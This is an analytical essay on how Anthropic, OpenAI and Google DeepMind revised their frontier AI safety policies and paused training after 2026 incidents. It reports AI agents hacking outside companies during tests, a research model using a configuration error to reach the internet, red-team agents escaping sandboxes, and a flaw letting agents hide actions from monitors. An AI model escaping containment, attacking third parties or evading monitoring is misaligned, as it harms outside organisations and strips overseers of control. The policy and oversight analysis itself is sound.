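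Anthropic changed several requirements just after breaking them or just before they became demanding. In an October 2024 review on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy extended the interval to six months, with Anthropic arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 security standard, version 2.2 removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by insiders contributed little to the dangers the standard was meant to prevent.

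On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, meaning that it couldn't fully automate the work of a junior researcher. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed both the threshold and the obligation, although Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the model's sabotage risks.

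This timing doesn't prove that the changes were self-serving. People discover a rule's faults when they have to apply it, so a company that was learning honestly would also revise its rules at these moments.

### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's old *Responsible Scaling Policy* consisted of *if-then commitments*. If a model could, for example, help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level or ASL. Version 2.2 (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Readers could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards.

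Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It had also committed to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing the weights of more capable models, but now only recommends this. Williams and Freund point out that no safeguard already in use became weaker, but that version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological risks without explanation.

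Version 3.0 still requires a delay in two situations. Both involve a *highly capable* model, originally defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
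- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's rewritten policy requires no pause in a close race with a less careful developer, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the rewrite. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to build highly capable models. If both competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them before going ahead. If one is careless, neither of the policy's conditions applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic also accepts that it will often know too little about competitors to tell whether either condition applies.

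### Roadmaps, risk reports and outside review

Version 3.0 also requires a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals. The goals aren't binding, but Anthropic promises to report openly on whether it meets them. One goal was to build a method that finds *jailbreaks* (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

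Anthropic keeps old goals on a public page after it completes or substantially changes them, so it can't drop them as quietly as many companies dropped their climate targets. But Anthropic chose the jailbreak goal and judged its own success in meeting it.

*Risk Reports*, due every three to six months, must assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models would pose similar dangers anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. However, the trust can't veto an amendment that removes its power to block such a decision.

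Anthropic must get outside experts to review a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. They have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic can act without waiting for their comments.

### Five months of amendments

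Later revisions tightened some parts of the new policy and loosened others. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose if it has removed material from a public report. But Anthropic now has to give full reports to only 200 employees, instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. Version 3.4 also still promises internal feedback, but no longer requires it to come from the "separate internal reviewers" promised in version 3.0.

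The most important changes concern the definition of a highly capable model. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without AI's contribution. Version 3.4 adds that the threshold is not met if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing.

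Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual pace this year, but AI tools doubled it, so it stayed the same as last year. This would arguably meet the threshold under version 3.1, but it wouldn't under version 3.4. Anthropic narrowed the definition because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't show. That aim is sensible, but the definition also determines when the delay conditions and compulsory outside review can apply, so narrowing it may postpone both even though their wording stays the same.

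### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite in an announcement, and Holden Karnofsky (2026) defended it at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and led the drafting, though he writes that the views are his own. Their main argument has four premises.

1. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do, so making one company's models safe isn't enough.
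2. If a careful developer paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace. The careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research.
3. One company probably can't meet the requirements for much more capable models in time. The research organisation RAND says its highest security standard is "currently not possible".
4. A pause by one company probably wouldn't persuade governments to act, because the evidence of danger is too ambiguous.

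It follows that Anthropic shouldn't promise to pause even if others don't. On the third premise, Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable chance of models reaching the old policy's higher thresholds within two years. He sees no plausible way to build the protections those thresholds require by then without slowing development, possibly for years.

His evidence for the fourth premise concerns biological weapons. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show convincingly that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at that point would have had little evidence to show a sceptical government.

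The second premise is the hardest to test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful developer's models add 0.5 percentage points a year to the risk of catastrophe, and a careless competitor's add 1.5. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls from 2 points to 1.5, unless the competitor's models become more dangerous without the careful developer's research and example. The pause does harm only if that effect is larger than 0.5 points. The competitor's models could also become less dangerous, since a company with nobody close behind may feel less need to hurry. Nobody has measured these effects, and a company that profits from continuing has an obvious interest in concluding that a pause would do harm.

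Every developer that considers itself more careful than its competitors can use the same argument. If they all do, none of them pauses, even if each would prefer a general pause. Anthropic describes this as a *collective action problem*, in which companies acting individually produce a result that is worse for everyone. Karnofsky, however, writes that he doesn't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He accepts that pausing alone might one day be the best choice, but doesn't think anyone can specify the right conditions for it in advance.

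### Thresholds that discourage honesty

The second argument is that Anthropic can describe a model's danger more honestly without the threat of a pause. The company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the tests often leave room for judgement. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have meant a very expensive pause. Staff therefore had a reason to conclude that it hadn't, which might have falsely reassured the public.

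Fines for self-reported incidents create the same problem. This is a good argument against letting a developer judge its own models when the judgement has serious consequences. But giving the judgement to an independent body would address the problem without removing the consequences. Version 3.0 doesn't remove the incentive entirely, because the remaining delay conditions still depend partly on whether Anthropic judges a model highly capable.

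The old thresholds did have benefits. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built *classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a written requirement gave them a common goal. He infers that commitments work best when they are ambitious but achievable. If he is right, a company can bind itself to such commitments at little risk, which makes it harder to justify leaving all the roadmap's goals non-binding.

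### What others had relied on

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise that other people had relied on. Some say employees repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and contrasted it with vaguer statements about not speeding up AI progress. Others say people chose jobs partly because of the policy, although there seem to be few detailed public accounts of such decisions.

Anthropic argues that its promise was never absolute. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this to any case where a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. But Williams and Freund note that this was in a footnote, and that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic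 responsible for the idea that the pledge meant "binding ourselves to the mast".

The pledge was never a credible commitment in the sense used earlier, because the board could change it at any time. This made it unwise to rely on the pledge, but doesn't excuse encouraging people to rely on it. Recruits and regulators now know how Anthropic treated this pledge, which may also make its future promises less useful to the company.

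Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but the views are their own. They were critical at first but became more positive. They compare three options: keeping the pledge and pausing, keeping it but using the footnote to carry on, or dropping it openly. They prefer the last because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because using the footnote would tempt the company to play down how much risk its own models added.

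They still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report that admits high risk and explains why the company went ahead. They also worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of its most capable models. They add that Anthropic should press harder for regulation if only collective action can work.

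Karnofsky argues that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy. Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy, however, is the same whether the reason is good or bad. The rewrite partly corrected an error, since the company had learned that its thresholds were too ambiguous to determine whether a model was dangerous. But it was also a reversal, because it removed an expensive duty before the duty could apply. Anthropic can still pause without a pledge, and it halted the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

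### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and competitor clauses

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework kept two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI can release a model with High capabilities if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, while Critical capabilities also require safeguards during development. The 2023 ratings already factored in safeguards, so this is a smaller change than it seems. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and left it to other company rules. An internal safety group reviews changes to the framework,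 but company leaders make the final decision, with oversight from a board committee.

Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a finished replacement framework yet.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The revisions made the framework more flexible, but also extended it to more risks. The February version added models that deceive the people overseeing them, and the September version added models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

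All three companies make some of their safeguards depend on what others do.

| Framework | When the company may use weaker safeguards | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic presses the US government to act |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has no clear lead, and some competitors lack strong safeguards | It maintains its ASL-3 protections |
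| OpenAI, 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI announces the change, adds no meaningful overall risk and stays more protective than the other developer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | None specified |

As written, OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding. But once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, a company can argue that almost anything it releases adds little further risk. Williams and Freund describe the temptation to make this argument when they discuss Anthropic's old footnote.

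These clauses could also lead one company after another to loosen its policy, much as one bank's exit from the climate alliance may have encouraged others to leave. OpenAI's clause applies only if another developer releases an inadequately protected system, so rewriting a policy wouldn't by itself trigger it. Google DeepMind's clause is easier to trigger because it depends on which measures other developers adopt.

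### Checking conduct against promises

In 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring guide for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

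A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that the company did what it promised. A company may protect its model weights well and keep the details secret, as many security experts would advise. Low scores are therefore strong evidence that outsiders can't check whether companies kept their promises, but only weak evidence that companies broke them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of the resulting documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can be disastrous. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework combining the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

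This study graded only documents, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework. Its criteria are also stricter than what the companies promised in Seoul. But it found that almost none of the frameworks specified the capability level at which the company would stop development. Most developers therefore had no clear commitment to pause that they could later abandon.

Outsiders can more easily judge whether a company has kept a promise when they can see the result. The Seoul signatories also agreed to publish information about their models' capabilities and risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until about three weeks later, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitment. Google said it was honouring its public commitments.

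### Whether the law now holds frameworks in place

California's requirement to publish and follow a framework had been in force for eight weeks when Anthropic released version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. The law had little effect on that change, partly because Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can therefore weaken its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the legally required document. It also has good reason to put its less demanding promises in the legal document, because it can be fined for breaking them.

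The law can still make a framework's wording matter more. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity, without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Before the law took effect, such a dispute could have damaged only the company's reputation. The risk of a penalty may also encourage developers to write frameworks that are easier to comply with.

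Some of Anthropic's additions may last longer because the law requires something similar. Williams and Freund find that its Risk Reports broadly match what developers must submit under California's law and the EU's code of practice. If Anthropic stopped publishing the reports, it would still have to give regulators much of the same information, but the public might see less of it.

The EU's code comes closest to preserving the old pause pledge. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, so Anthropic remained bound by a similar promise in Europe after dropping its own. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must explain them to the Commission, which can now impose fines. A company can stop following the code, but it would then have to show in some other way that it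 complies with the AI Act.

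## How AI companies changed course after the incidents of 2026

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI made the decision. Within days Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move there unless the directors resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

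A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not worries about safety or the pace of development. The case therefore isn't direct evidence of what happens to a safety policy. But a board that wanted to halt a model's training would depend on the same staff and investors. The staff also had money at stake, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. People without a vote decided the result, as they did at Nvidia three years later.

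### OpenAI stops and restarts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down a service that its training relied on when it discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

A company that can change its safety rules in a day may still take months to discover, or to admit, that they failed. OpenAI took longer to notice the problem than to act on it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Anthropic found that its models had hacked three organisations only after it reviewed 141,000 past test runs. Google's Gemini broke into three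 companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

OpenAI announced further restrictions in August. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities, until that work met stricter security rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and restarted it on 28 August. Other research and training continued, as did OpenAI's products.

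The new safeguards required substantial computing power and time. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" for their work to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

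The next failure came on 20 September, 23 days after the big run restarted. A research model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then had teams of its own agents attack the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

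OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Outsiders who relied on its announcements would have thought for three weeks that the pause was still in force.

Staff seem to have directly influenced OpenAI's next decision. KTVU reports that the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September over safety concerns that its researchers had raised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back.

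That document describes the procedure OpenAI now follows. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access. It also requires *safety cases*, structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. IT之家 also reports that a new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

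An internal safety group, overseen by a board committee, "may" review these decisions. The word "may" seems to let OpenAI choose which decisions the group sees. The committee has had the power to delay releases since 2024, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

### What staff and chief executives asked for

In July 2026, staff at several frontier developers published a letter on the pace of AI development. It asked for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Those tools don't exist yet, so no employer could have met the request alone, whereas four directors could have met the demand in the 2023 letter at OpenAI the same day.

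Staff may have more influence when they choose where to work. In an essay on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He wrote that after a few recruits did this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that some candidates name a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about what matters to recruits.

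Amodei had already raised the letter's theme in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents with harmful aims could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed three steps: each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access; developers in democracies would agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress; and governments would then coordinate worldwide. He accepted that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support. The banks' climate alliance had the same difficulty with competition law.

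Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and xAI joined the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Six weeks earlier, Meta had disclosed that Muse had hacked another company during a test.

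Zuckerberg's position is consistent, since a company that can delay its own model may not need a common rule. But it doesn't help a competitor that wants to slow down and fears that Meta will carry on. OpenAI complained of this problem in November, saying it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

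The September statements had less visible effect on the companies' schedules than the incidents did. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI stopped training eight days after the essay, but it did so because a model had got onto the internet.

### Anthropic's delay of 30 November

Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case of a developer slowing down without an accident of its own to explain it. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. WPXI reports that Anthropic postponed *pretraining*, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

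Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". It would use the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, which means making models behave as people intend. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects will continue during the delay.

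Anthropic also paused the general release of some new frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The Standard reports that it postponed the full internal use of one model. Its recent products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, weren't affected because it had already released them on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*.

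Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model for security and alignment work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Amodei presents the wait as a "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.

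A two-week wait slows researchers only slightly, because they can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes them 20% faster, they lose less than three days of work by going without it for 14 days. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, which would lose them 12 to 18 days on the same assumption. The wait may be more useful for finding faults. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports the company's warning that a model could pass its flaws on to its successors in ways that are hard to detect.

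The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei points out that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company with a three-month lead would give up half of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. On that estimate, six weeks of progress now would equal about 12 weeks at the earlier rate, with a range of 8 to 18 weeks.

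Anthropic also appears to have done more than its safety policy required. The policy still requires a delay under two conditions, but Amodei doesn't seem to have relied on either. Because the old pause pledge was gone, Anthropic could set the length and terms of the pause itself.

### What investors can do about a pause

Anthropic had told investors about the delay before it told the public. In the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, it said it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic also warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic presented the same delay as a business risk before the listing and as an example of safety leadership after it.

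The earlier disclosure also makes the announcement more credible. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Buyers who had read the warning would also find it harder to claim that the delay deceived them.

Ordinary shareholders probably can't vote down a pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special class of share, and that they and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Their control protects a pause from impatient investors, but it would also protect a decision by the founders to end one too early.

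The founders still face financial pressure. The Business Times reports that Anthropic has committed to spend more than $500 billion in the coming years, and it will presumably owe much of that whether or not it is training a new model. According to thezvi, the company also told investors that its business would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. The 14-day wait and the law Amodei wants would both slow that work.

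Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to close at $106.45. MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy it, so the price can't show what investors thought of the delay. Scripps News puts the company's value at about $1.3 trillion, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

### Who decided, and who can check

OpenAI and Anthropic made all these decisions themselves. Neither seems to have published a record of who took part in each one, but formal authority at each company lay with its executives and, above them, its board. Only those people could have blocked a pause, and they needed no outside approval to end one. Both companies have promised to stop if the danger becomes too great, but each judges for itself whether that point has come. OpenAI said in September that it would slow or stop whenever continuing posed an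 "unacceptable safety risk", and Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely.

| Measure | Dates | What ended it, or would end it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: training of models intended for release | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Stronger security and wider monitoring | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs | Little at the time; METR is due to study the largest run |
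| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Attacks by its own agents, then repairs | Little until OpenAI's account of 23 October |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Held back since 28 September | OpenAI's safety standards | Whether the model is on sale |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January at the earliest | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | The prospectus, and whatever evaluators may see |
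| Anthropic: general release of some frontier models | Announced on 30 November | Better detection and prevention of misuse | Whether the models are on sale |
| Anthropic: research use of each new model | 14 days after training | The passage of time | Only what evaluators may see |

Checking whether a company is training a model requires access to its internal systems, whereas a release is public. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day wait. The first objection may be slightly overstated, because METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and may have known about the schedule. But Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

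Both companies have promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. They have let evaluators in, but thezvi writes that neither gives them everything the promise implied, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators. METR, for example, will examine the alignment and monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

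Evaluators can find serious faults but cannot force a company to fix them. In October, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in its internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the patches.

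### Quick correction and quick resumption

These pauses support the view that companies with few constraints can correct themselves quickly. OpenAI twice stopped work soon after it discovered a failure, while the EU needed 250 days to postpone part of a law. Anthropic delayed a model before any accident because it expected the danger to grow. A legislature would have struggled to order such a delay in time, since it would first have had to learn about the planned training run.

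OpenAI's second failure supports the opposite view, that the same freedom lets a company resume too soon. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening and attacking its research environments before it restarted the big run in August. A model still got out in September, and OpenAI's own agents then found further ways to escape. The August restart was probably premature, but the September incident was much smaller than July's, and OpenAI contained it. The company also reported that its agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

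OpenAI's 11-day pause was the right length if the necessary repairs took 11 days. But a company has reason to restart early even if it assesses the danger honestly, because it pays for the whole delay but suffers only part of the harm from an accident.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of a pause costs a developer $10 million. The first day of repairs reduces the expected harm from an accident by $40 million, the second by $39 million, and so on. For society, the pause is worth its cost for about 30 days. If the developer would bear only half the harm, it does best to restart after about 20 days, and if it would bear a quarter, it has almost no reason to pause at all. If a competitor keeps training, each day of the pause costs the developer more, so it restarts even sooner.

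Lawsuits can make a developer pay for more of the harm it causes. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face incident among 80 that showed a "loss of control". Amodei argues that new AI laws shouldn't weaken companies' existing liability for harm, and that complying with those laws shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, both chief executives proposed ways to bind their competitors as well. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they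 do not say who would verify compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

Amodei instead wants a law under which government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and regulators could block their training as well as their release. His position on state laws had changed quickly. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise that part, and by 30 November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

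A regulator with the power to block training could prevent a premature restart, but it might also be slow to approve a safe one. Companies could get part of the benefit by making it easier to stop than to restart. OpenAI already expects staff to pause an activity if its monitors raise a top-priority alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. A company could then require several people to agree before work resumes, including an outside evaluator who had checked the repairs. Each of them would be a veto player, able to block the restart.

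False alarms would do more harm under such a rule, and a company's leaders could abolish it as easily as they had adopted it unless a law or contract prevented them. Anthropic doesn't need any outsider's consent to decide whether to begin pretraining in January.
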